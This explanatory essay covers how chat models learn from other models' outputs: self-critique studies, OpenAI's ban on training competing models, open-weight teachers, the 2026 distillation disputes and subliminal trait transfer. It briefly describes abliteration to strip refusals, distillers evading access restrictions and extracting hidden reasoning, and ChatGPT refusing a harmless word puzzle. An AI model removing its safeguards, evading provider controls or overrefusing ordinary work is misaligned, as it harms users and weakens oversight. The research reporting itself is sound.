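In July 2023, Yang, Klein and colleagues tested something close to this in *RLCD*. They had LLaMA write two answers to each prompt and judge which was better, using Anthropic's wording for harmlessness, then trained a reward model on its judgements. They also tried a method without a judge, in which LLaMA wrote one answer to a prompt describing the assistant's reply as harmless and another to a prompt describing it as harmful, and they labelled the first answer as better. The table shows how often the reward model from each method agreed with human choices on 2,000 comparisons.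 Guessing would give 50%.

| Source of labels | Harmlessness, 7B | Harmlessness, 30B | Helpfulness, 7B | Helpfulness, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA's judgements | 35.6% | 45.7% | 60.6% | 66.2% |
| Contrasting prompts | 52.4% | 55.9% | 64.4% | 66.7% |

Even with 30 billion parameters, LLaMA was worse than chance at judging harm, partly because its two answers were often alike. In one case, both helped a user to insult someone publicly, yet LLaMA scored one well above the other. The prompts also contained no worked examples, and Yang and colleagues noted that Anthropic had needed both them and well over 10 billion parameters to beat chance.

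The smaller LLaMA was better at writing contrasting answers than at judging them. When the researchers had it relabel the contrasting pairs, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. With the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, this fell to 55%. Similarly, the way Hugging Face's team produced the two answers in each pair determined which one counted as better.

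A method for aligning a small LLaMA without a teacher model existed by July 2023. The aligned model beat the untuned LLaMA on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the researchers did not compare it with Alpaca or Vicuna, as a developer choosing a method would have wanted.

Starting from a distilled chat model didn't necessarily solve the problem. *Self-Refine* (2023) asked models to improve their answers using their own feedback. Vicuna-13B could write first answers but often failed to produce feedback in the required format. When asked to revise, it repeated itself or invented a conversation. The researchers suspected that training on conversations had made Vicuna worse at following worked examples, which Hugging Face relied on.

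### Later tests on 7- to 9-billion-parameter models

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-critique on four newer chat models. They first suppressed each model's tendency to refuse by removing one direction from its internal activations, a technique called abliteration. They then gave each model 90 harmful requests and asked it to critique its answers and rewrite them. They did no training, so the study measures only the step that produces the data.

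The results depended heavily on the model. The table compares them with scores on a test of everyday moral judgement before and after abliteration. Guessing on this test gives a score of about 50%.

| Model | Moral test, before | Moral test, after | Reduction in harm from self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2% | 59.4% | Large |
| Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 56.8% | 56.2% | Largest |
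| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 73.7% | 71.8% | Limited |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 73.7% | 53.7% | Limited |

Gemma and Qwen often failed to identify the harm in their own answers, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer without making it safer. Llama 3.1 usually identified the harm, but often just added a warning and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

Abliteration may have caused some of these failures. After abliteration, Qwen almost always replied "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong, though it could still identify harm in multiple-choice questions. Mistral-7B-Instruct had few guardrails, so Hugging Face didn't have to abliterate it. The study therefore shows that a small model can criticise itself usefully, but it is less reliable evidence about which models can't.

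In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) also trained a model, first fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on GPT-4's answers to Alpaca-style instructions. The resulting model answered Anthropic's prompts, then critiqued and rewrote its answers, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the rewrites. For DPO, GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer in each of about 5,000 pairs. The training thus relied on OpenAI's models for both the chat data and the harmlessness judgments, and on Llama only for the critiques and rewrites.

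| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first questions | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up questions | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The model became safer but less helpful. After finishing an answer, it would repeatedly wish the user a great day and offer further help. Zhang traced this to rewrites that contained repeated emojis, and concluded that small models may be too weak to learn from their own output.

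The experiment is not enough to support that conclusion, because it included no larger model for comparison. Zhang seems to have fine-tuned on the rewrites alone at that stage, while Hugging Face mixed rewrites with many ordinary conversations and reported neither looping answers nor a clear loss of helpfulness. This difference in data could explain the different results as well as a limit on small models could.

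In a follow-up project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang had GPT-4o-mini clean about 22,000 of the model's responses before training. Training then ran smoothly, but Zhang did not report how the trained model behaved on new prompts. This project, too, used a proprietary model to make up for weak self-critique, although a few lines of code could probably have removed the repeated emojis.

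Self-critique looks much less promising for improving answers in general. *RefineBench* (2025) tested whether models could improve their answers over several turns without being told what was wrong. Even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached only 31.3%, and most models stayed level or got slightly worse. When the researchers told the models what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% by the third turn. A written principle may help in a similar way, because it gives the model a specific kind of fault to look for, such as illegal or dangerous content, rather than any possible improvement.

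Weak models were therefore a good reason to avoid self-critique in the spring of 2023, when a small team had to choose between LLaMA and an early imitation of ChatGPT. This reason was much less convincing by October, when Zephyr came out. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Anthropic's principles and prompts were available by then, so Zephyr's developers could have trained it to be helpful on outputs from OpenAI's models and still written its safety rules themselves.

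## The ban on training competing models, and who obeyed it

Most of the distilled models described so far depended on outputs from OpenAI, whose terms of use from March 2023 said that customers may not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Self-alignment avoided this restriction, which should have made it more attractive. But the companies that changed their practices because of the ban mostly replaced OpenAI's models with human writers or open-weight teachers, not with self-alignment.

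### What the clause covered

The same terms gave customers OpenAI's rights in the answers they received. A customer could publish or sell an answer but couldn't train a competing model on it. GPT-4's ratings were also outputs, so the ban applied to UltraFeedback's scores as well as Alpaca's answers.

OpenAI did not define "compete". It sells general chat models, so Alpaca and Vicuna look like clear competitors, but a university could argue that a free research model takes no customers from anyone. OpenAI's business terms of late 2023 did allow customers to train models that sort or classify data, provided they kept those models in-house.

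OpenAI had difficulty controlling posted conversations because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. ChatGPT users who posted conversations on ShareGPT had accepted OpenAI's terms, but they didn't break the ban because they weren't training a model. LMSYS then trained Vicuna on conversations it got from ShareGPT, not from OpenAI. If nobody at LMSYS had held an OpenAI account, OpenAI would have had no contract to enforce, but LMSYS used GPT-4 to grade Vicuna, so it had accepted the terms. The ban covers output "from the Services", and OpenAI could have argued that this included other users' conversations on ShareGPT, but it never tested the argument in court.

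Copyright normally binds even people who never agreed to a contract, but American law requires a human author, so a chatbot's answers probably have no copyright. Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued this in a 2024 article, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. They found that AI companies had suspended some accounts but none had sought damages or an injunction over such terms. They also thought courts would be even less likely to uphold bans on competition than bans on harmful uses.

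LMSYS still acted as though the clause mattered. It limited Vicuna's demo to noncommercial use, citing OpenAI's terms among its reasons. It also did not publish its copy of the conversations, though other people uploaded copies.

### How the restriction disappeared from datasets

The ban became less visible as developers reused one another's data.

| Dataset or model | What OpenAI's models supplied | Licence | Mentions competing with OpenAI? |
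|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca's data | Tasks and answers | Noncommercial or permissive, depending on the file | Yes, in two of the files |
| UltraChat | Whole conversations | MIT | No |
| UltraFeedback | Ratings and some answers | MIT | No |
| Zephyr | Training data, through UltraChat and UltraFeedback | MIT | No |

UltraFeedback's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the dataset. The Tsinghua researchers could give away their own rights in it, but they could not release anyone from a contract with OpenAI. A developer who had an OpenAI account and trained a commercial chatbot on UltraFeedback might therefore have complied with the dataset's licence but broken OpenAI's terms, and could not have learned this from the licence alone.

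Many of the missing warnings were probably due to carelessness. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 fine-tuning datasets back to their sources. It found that on popular hosting sites over 70% of the licences were missing and over 50% of those listed were wrong. The problem went well beyond data from OpenAI's models, so missing warnings don't show that developers were hiding where their data came from. The group's software let users decide whether to treat OpenAI's terms as a restriction, which was sensible because the law was unclear.

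### Human writers: Dolly and OpenAssistant

Databricks gave the clearest evidence that the clause changed a company's plans. After it released the first Dolly, which was trained on Alpaca's data, people most often asked whether they could use the model commercially. When it announced Dolly 2.0, Databricks quoted OpenAI's clause and explained that it had made a new dataset to avoid the restriction.

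Databricks held a contest to get its more than 5,000 employees to write instructions and answers. It asked for seven kinds of task, including brainstorming, creative writing and summaries of Wikipedia passages, and told staff not to use a chatbot. Motivated by a nightly leaderboard and prizes for the top 20 writers, employees wrote over 15,000 examples within about a week. Databricks then closed the contest, partly out of concern for their productivity.

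Databricks did not report what its 15,000 examples cost. At five minutes each, they would take 1,250 hours to write. That comes to about $26,000 at the $21 an hour that Stanford paid its crowdworkers, or $94,000 if a software employee's time costs $75 an hour. Alpaca's data had cost under $500. The extra expense was large for a university group but small for a company that wanted to sell services based on the result.

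OpenAssistant relied mainly on volunteers to produce its data. More than 13,000 people wrote and rated about 161,000 messages in 35 languages, and the project released them under a licence that allowed commercial use. Few groups could have repeated the effort, because coordinating so many people took months, but any developer could download the data from April 2023.

LMSYS's MT-Bench results from June 2023 give some idea of what developers lost in quality by avoiding ChatGPT's answers.

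| Model | Base model | Who wrote the answers | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly 2.0 | Pythia 12B | Databricks employees | 3.28 |
| OpenAssistant | Pythia 12B | Volunteers | 4.32 |
| Guanaco | LLaMA 33B | OpenAssistant's volunteers | 6.53 |
| Vicuna | LLaMA 33B | ChatGPT | 7.12 |

The fairest comparison is between Guanaco and Vicuna, which had the same base model. University of Washington researchers trained Guanaco on fewer than 10,000 of the volunteers' conversations, while Vicuna was trained on over ten times as many conversations from ChatGPT. Vicuna led by 0.59 points, but GPT-4 was the judge and probably favoured Vicuna's ChatGPT-like style, so people might have noticed a smaller difference.

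The base model seems to have mattered more. Guanaco scored 2.21 points above OpenAssistant's Pythia model, although both were trained on data from the same volunteers. Guanaco was nearly three times the size, which explains some of the gap. But it was built on LLaMA, which, unlike Pythia, was not licensed for commercial use. For a company in spring 2023, Meta's licence was therefore probably a bigger obstacle to building a good chatbot than OpenAI's clause.

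The same problem made self-alignment unattractive to companies such as Databricks, since there was no sign that Pythia could follow written rules as well as Dromedary's method required. Databricks did not mention considering self-alignment.

### Companies that stayed away from OpenAI's outputs

Other large companies were careful too. In March 2023, the news site The Information reported that a Google researcher had objected to training Bard on ShareGPT conversations. Google denied using any ShareGPT or ChatGPT data. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute worked with Stanford on the study that compared GPT-4's answers with its ratings, and the institute stated in that paper that it used no OpenAI or Anthropic data internally. It did not explain its policy, but it evidently treated a published experiment differently from its own products.

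In its paper on HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from 2024, Nvidia says that companies such as OpenAI restrict the commercial use of preference data distilled from their models. So it paid human annotators to rate about 10,000 pairs of answers, and published the ratings under a licence that allowed commercial use.

Companies with products to sell and money for lawyers were thus the likeliest to obey the clause. They could also best afford the alternatives.

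### A third option: open-weight teachers

In December 2023, Mistral AI released Mixtral, an open-weight chat model comparable to GPT-3.5, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence did not restrict what developers did with the model's outputs, so a company could now distil a strong chat model without OpenAI's permission or thousands of human writers.

In March 2024, IBM researchers published LAB (Large-Scale Alignment for ChatBots), a method designed to reduce reliance on human annotation and "proprietary models like GPT-4". Developers using LAB draw up a tree of the skills and knowledge an assistant should have. They write a few examples for each branch, such as three emails for a branch on writing emails. A teacher model generates more examples of the same kind, using supplied documents for branches that involve facts, and then filters out bad ones. Developers train the student model on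 the knowledge first and the skills afterwards.

The researchers used Mixtral to generate about 1.2 million examples this way and trained two student models.

| Student | Base model | Teacher | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlinite (IBM) | Mistral 7B | Mixtral | 7.66 |
| Zephyr | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 7.34 |
| Labradorite (IBM) | Llama 2 13B | Mixtral | 7.23 |
| WizardLM 1.2 | Llama 2 13B | OpenAI models | 7.20 |

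These scores show that by early 2024 a developer could stop using OpenAI's outputs without scoring lower on the most popular test. They don't prove that Mixtral was a better teacher than GPT-4, since IBM also changed how it chose the tasks and used far more data than Hugging Face had for Zephyr.

IBM had experience with self-alignment, because its researchers had helped create Dromedary. It also wanted independence from OpenAI, but it still published a method, LAB, that used a separate teacher model. The LAB paper does not explain why IBM preferred a separate teacher. Convenience is a plausible reason, because a ready-made chat model can write usable answers without the sixteen rules and large base model that Dromedary used.

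Much like OpenAI's terms, Meta's July 2023 licence for Llama 2 barred developers from using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. But it made an exception for Llama 2 itself and models derived from it. Self-alignment of Llama 2, as in Dromedary-2, was therefore one of the few ways to train on the model's outputs that Meta plainly allowed.

Meta dropped this restriction a year later. Under the licence for Llama 3.1, developers could train other models on its outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name and displayed the words "Built with Llama". Companies with more than 700 million monthly users still needed Meta's permission.

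In June 2024 Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, partly so that other developers could generate training data with it, and claimed no ownership of the model's outputs. Nvidia had used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples to align the model, and over 98% of the alignment data was synthetic. Mixtral generated the first batch. Nvidia trained an intermediate Nemotron model on that batch, found that it surpassed Mixtral, and used it to generate the next one. The process began as distillation and ended close to self-alignment, although Nvidia used a reward model trained on human ratings, rather than a short list of principles, to judge answers.

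DeepSeek went further with R1 in January 2025, using the MIT licence and explicitly permitting distillation.

These open-weight teachers did more to solve the legal problem than to give developers control over what their models learned. Mistral AI did not disclose what it had trained Mixtral's chat version on, so IBM couldn't know whose judgements about harmful or contested requests Merlinite was learning. IBM could, however, keep Mixtral's weights and retrain with the same teacher at any time, while developers who used GPT-4 depended on OpenAI to keep offering the same version.

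### Little enforcement until 2026

OpenAI rarely acted against developers who ignored the clause. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (2026) that the clause had "largely gone unenforced", with only one prominent case of a company losing access before the recent disputes with Chinese developers. He probably meant ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose account OpenAI suspended in December 2023 after The Verge reported that the company had used OpenAI's models while developing its own.

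In an earlier Interconnects post, Lambert recalled that American academics and open developers used to worry a great deal about the clause, and that this worry faded only later in 2024. He did not say why it faded, but by then they had seen no action against small developers and had good open-weight teacher models.

Large companies broke the rule too. At the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk said AI companies generally distil one another's models and, when pressed, answered "Partly."

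After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, which provoked a backlash. According to *Distilling the arguments down*, journalists compared OpenAI's complaint with those of authors and publishers whose work AI companies had used without permission, and the companies quickly stopped complaining in public. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took their complaints to Congress.

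### Sixteen million exchanges

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
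| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic said the companies had broken its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not sell access to Claude in China. They reached Claude mainly through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic linked the campaigns to these companies through network data, account details and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It described this evidence in general terms, so outsiders can't check it.

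DeepSeek's requests are the most relevant to values, although they made up under 1% of the total. Some asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, much as the Tsinghua team had used GPT-4 for UltraFeedback. Others asked for "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those topics. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to write answers that followed a policy Anthropic had not chosen. A teacher model doesn't always pass on its own values, because the student's developer can tell it what kind of answer to write.

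The accusations grew over the summer. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5. On 30 September OpenAI said it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by late July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence.

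### The American agencies' advisory

In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning about Chinese companies that distil American models. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's report, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

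The agencies offered little evidence for that last claim. They listed the American models each company had used and the skills it wanted, but did not estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without this data.

Some of the list is also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies said that DeepSeek distilled various models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also on the list, came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek released later versions of both R1 and V3, which may account for some of the entries, but it can't have used all the listed models to train the original R1.

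The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under Apache 2.0, so distilling it would not ordinarily break a ban on training competing models. By listing it alongside closed models, the agencies blurred the difference between ordinary distillation and unauthorised access, though they recognised distillation in general as a legitimate technique.

### What the accused companies replied

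None of the three companies in Anthropic's February report had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot responded in July, after it released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said that K3 improved through original changes to its architecture, not from copying an existing model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), which carried his denial, also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI criticised K3 but conceded that distillation alone could not explain its performance.

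Randy Xia, another Moonshot employee, joked in reply to Kratsios that Moonshot must have set a Guinness World Record by building a frontier model in 15 days, since by his account Claude Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, 2026). The dates make it very unlikely that Fable shaped most of K3's training. They don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, which can take days or even hours, or show whether Moonshot used the older Claude models that the agencies later listed.

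Outside researchers also pointed to the lack of published evidence (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). The Chinese government rejected the July accusation and said the country's AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). In September, the government threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

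Anthropic's detailed published figures make it likely that Chinese companies trained on Claude's outputs on a large scale, and Moonshot's denials cover only K3. How much the companies gained from this training is much less certain.

### Lambert's case that the effect is overstated

Lambert accepted that the companies had distilled Claude, but doubted that this was crucial to their success. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Ai2's Olmo 3 used only about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next large model.

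Lambert also argued that a developer can't simply add a stronger model's answers to its training data and expect to improve. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher model makes a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The best models also depend increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Another company's model can supply the problems or grade the attempts, but it can't make the attempts. Lambert did think distillation could greatly improve a skill for which a developer has no training process of its own, which fits the focus on tool use and coding.

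He worried more that Congress and the White House would respond by restricting open-weight models built in China. Academics and small companies in the West depend on these models, he wrote, and replacing them would take at least six months. Much American work already builds on them. Nvidia's recent Nemotron models were trained largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models, and Ai2's Olmo models on those of a mixture of open and closed models.

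This raises the licensing problem of 2023 again on a larger scale. If a Chinese developer trained on Claude's answers and released its model under a permissive licence, an American company that distils that model has no contract with Anthropic to break, but may still be training on Claude's outputs indirectly. The American company would have no way to tell which of its model's behaviours came from Anthropic and which from the Chinese developer.

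Others shared Lambert's caution. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models. Lemley and Henderson had gone further in 2024, arguing there were good reasons to leave many of these terms unenforceable because they discourage honest research, limit competition and create something like copyright where the law provides none. They wanted legislators, not companies, to decide which uses of AI to forbid. Their proposal would remove the ban on competing models but would not oblige a company to serve customers it suspects of distillation.

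### Why the companies call it a safety problem

The companies object to distillation as a safety risk as well as a breach of contract. Anthropic argued in February and October that a distiller can copy dangerous abilities, such as those in cybersecurity, without copying the safeguards. In November, OpenAI also called distillation a safety issue. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same argument about unauthorised distillation.

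The experiments of 2023 support part of this argument. A company that asks Claude only for code will collect few refusals for its model to learn from, just as Alpaca's data contained few. But models trained on ShareGPT conversations picked up ChatGPT's refusals, so distillation doesn't necessarily remove safeguards. Whether the new model has them depends on what the distiller asks for and whether it adds its own safety training.

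### Defences against copying hidden reasoning

Since 2025, a model's full reasoning has been the most valuable thing to copy. Closed companies no longer show it, and their recent defences focus on keeping it hidden.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic called the evidence early. It can also count only the harvesting it detects, so any undetected harvesting would make the defences look more effective than they were.

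OpenAI published its own account, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on 20 November. It describes a defence that combines changes to how models are trained with monitoring and action against users' accounts. In internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). That is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried, but distillers will look for others.

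These defences do much less to protect ordinary answers, which a company has to show its customers. Martindale (2026) noted in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that buying other people's conversations remains hard to stop. LMSYS had done much the same with ShareGPT, but without paying. A developer can still use visible text to train a chatbot to copy Claude's or ChatGPT's manner and refusals.

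Measures against distillers also burden honest researchers. Anthropic said in February that it had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because distillers exploited those routes most. The American agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An academic wrongly suspected of distilling might unknowingly publish results based on altered answers.

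### Did the ban deter anyone?

In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's ban affected how developers labelled their models more than how they trained them. Stanford and LMSYS restricted commercial use but still trained on OpenAI's outputs, and the Tsinghua team and Hugging Face published under a licence that did not mention the ban. The risk to researchers was small because OpenAI might have closed their accounts but had no history of pursuing them, and they didn't need an account to use a dataset that was already public.

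The ban deterred some companies. Databricks and Nvidia both cited restrictions of this kind as a reason for making their own data, and IBM and Toyota also avoided proprietary outputs. None of the four is known to have chosen self-alignment because of such restrictions. In early 2023 the base models that companies could use commercially were weak, so human writers were a safer choice than self-alignment. Llama 2 removed that obstacle in July. For about five months, until Mixtral offered an easier option, self-alignment was a serious option for a company that wanted a commercial model without buying human data or using OpenAI's.

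Stricter enforcement of the ban in 2026 is unlikely to make developers prefer self-alignment to training on another model's outputs. A developer that loses access to Claude or GPT-6 can use an open-weight model whose licence permits distillation, and a small developer's requests for only ten thousand answers are unlikely to resemble the campaigns that Anthropic describes. Self-alignment would become much more attractive if governments also restricted Chinese open-weight models, but developers could still use American and European ones.

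Reinforcement learning is giving developers a stronger reason than any licence does to train a model on its own outputs. But it rewards the model for solving a problem or passing a test, so it improves ability without requiring anyone to write down how the assistant should treat a contested question. A developer can therefore stop using proprietary teacher models entirely without choosing its own model's values.

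## Removing or replacing a teacher's values

A developer who had distilled an OpenAI model could try to change the values the student model had picked up. In 2023 several people deleted unwanted answers from the training data and trained again. Later, a few teams wrote down their own values and trained models to follow them. How well either approach works depends on how values get from training data into a model, and the most useful measurements of this process come from 2025 and 2026.

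### The "uncensored" chatbots of 2023

WizardLM and Wizard-Vicuna were LLaMA chatbots trained on ChatGPT's answers. Eric Hartford, an independent developer, released versions of both that refused far fewer requests than the originals. He explained in *Uncensored Models* that he removed as many refusals and biased answers as he could from the training data, then repeated the original training on the rest. Someone else had already done much the same for Vicuna.

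Hartford thought OpenAI's alignment was "actually pretty good" for public chatbots. But everyone who distilled ChatGPT got that alignment whether they wanted it or not, and he believed it reflected American popular culture and progressive politics. He wanted other countries, religions and political parties to be able to have their own models. He also complained that refusals interfered with legitimate work, such as writing a novel with murderous characters, and he thought a program on his own computer should do what he asked. Finally, he argued that developers who wanted to add their own values had to start from a chat model that had none.

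One example he objected to is a prompt in WizardLM's data that asks for help with a puzzle in which a spy hides the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotes about success. ChatGPT refused on the grounds that it could not assist with espionage. A student model trained on that answer would learn to refuse harmless word games.

One objection to the uncensored models is that they would also help people who meant harm. The documentation page for *Wizard Vicuna 7B Uncensored* says that the model has no guardrails and that users are responsible for what they do with it, but this doesn't protect anyone a user harms. Hartford argued that wanting to know how to build a bomb is different from building one. Most people who ask don't intend to build one, but the model gives the same answer to those who do.

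A reader of Hartford's post wrote that refusals are fairly easy to spot, but asked how he would recognise a biased answer without adding a bias of his own. Hartford doesn't explain in the post how he did this. A refusal usually contains a stock phrase, whereas an answer that favours one side of a dispute may look like any other.

Deletion has other limits. The documentation for *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b* says that LLaMA has "inherent ethical beliefs", so no version of it is truly uncensored. The student still learns from all the ChatGPT answers that remain after filtering.

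### Where a model's opinions come from

To find out when a model acquires its opinions, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and questioned them throughout training. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Averaging these probabilities gives the model's position on a topic T:

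v(T) = (average p(support), average p(neutral), average p(oppose)).

The change in v(T) over a stage of training shows how far that stage moved the model. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

They first fine-tuned each base model on either Alpaca's data or WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows what happened to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers about immigration.

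| Training data | Usual stance in the data, all topics | Change in neutral answers | Change in supportive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Neutral (72.3%) | +38 points | – |
| Alpaca | Supportive (67%) | +1 point | +15 points |

The model moved towards the stance expressed in its training data, and when it was trained on WildChat, most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Neither dataset was made to teach opinions.

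OpenAI's models wrote the answers in both datasets, but the students trained on them expressed different values. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 tends to give neutral answers that resemble refusals, while the answers in synthetic instruction data tend to be agreeable. The questions also differed, since WildChat's users often asked for opinions and Alpaca's data mostly consists of tasks. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a student of OpenAI's models doesn't simply inherit one fixed set of OpenAI values.

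It also suggests that removing refusals from WildChat would probably make the student more opinionated, in whichever direction the remaining answers leaned, because some of the neutral answers would be gone. Alpaca's data has few refusals to remove, and filtering them out would leave its supportive answers in place.

### Why ratings changed opinions less

Bhatia and colleagues then used three methods to train the fine-tuned models on preference data, including UltraFeedback. They concluded that this stage causes "minimal to no" change in values, although their figures for UltraFeedback are less clear.

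| Method | Change in support: abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +7 points | +2 | +1 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | +5 | +11 | +20 |
| SimPO (a variant of DPO) | +11 | +18 | +27 |

On climate change, SimPO raised support by more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had raised support for immigration. The conclusion fits DPO better than SimPO, although DPO also lowered the share of neutral answers by 10 to 13 points.

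UltraFeedback usually has a weak effect because the preferred and rejected answers take similar positions and differ mainly in style or length. To test this explanation, the researchers had a large Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. With the supportive answers marked as preferred, DPO raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. With the opposing answers preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO changed almost nothing in either case because of its penalty for drift.

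This suggests that GPT-3.5's dialogues shaped Zephyr's opinions more than GPT-4's ratings did, though nobody has traced those opinions directly. A developer who wants to replace a teacher's values through preference training needs pairs of answers that differ in the values they express, and UltraFeedback contains few such pairs.

### Opinions learned from arithmetic

Two studies from October 2026 suggest that developers may not be able to avoid a teacher's values by collecting only its answers to factual questions.

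*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes teachers trained to hold particular opinions, then distilled into three student models using only tasks such as arithmetic problems and multiple-choice questions. The data contained no questions about opinions, yet all three students moved towards their teachers' preferences. This happened even when the students didn't improve at the task. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two options per question, they stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

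One possible explanation is that the opinion training changed how often the teachers chose the first or second option, and the students copied that habit. This was a problem with WinoGrande. But the teachers' habits changed much less on MMLU, and the students still picked up the teachers' opinions.

*Imprinting* (2026) reports a similar result for caution about harm. The researchers made one version of a Qwen model more willing to accept harm and another more inclined to avoid it, then distilled both on ordinary tasks. All three student models became less cautious when taught by the harm-accepting version than when taught by the unmodified teacher, and more cautious when taught by the harm-avoiding version. The students also got better at the tasks.

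This complicates Anthropic's argument that distillers can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, since the students learned some of their teachers' caution along with their skills. It doesn't refute the argument, because the researchers had deliberately exaggerated the teachers' attitudes, and a model with a general tendency to avoid harm may not reliably refuse to help with a cyberattack.

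### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is a more extreme version of this effect, in which a student model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment.

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
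2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student model on the numbers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often answers that it is the cat.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student had the same base model. Their explanation, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) outlines, relies on that shared starting point. In simplified form, suppose the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + δ, where δ is the small change that makes it love cats. On any set of inputs, including number lists, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J measures how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes a small step of size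 η to match the teacher's outputs, its parameters change by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between that step and δ is

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

Whatever the inputs are about, the student can't move away from the teacher and usually moves a little towards it. The argument fails for a student with a different base model, because its parameters have different roles and δ no longer stands for a love of cats.

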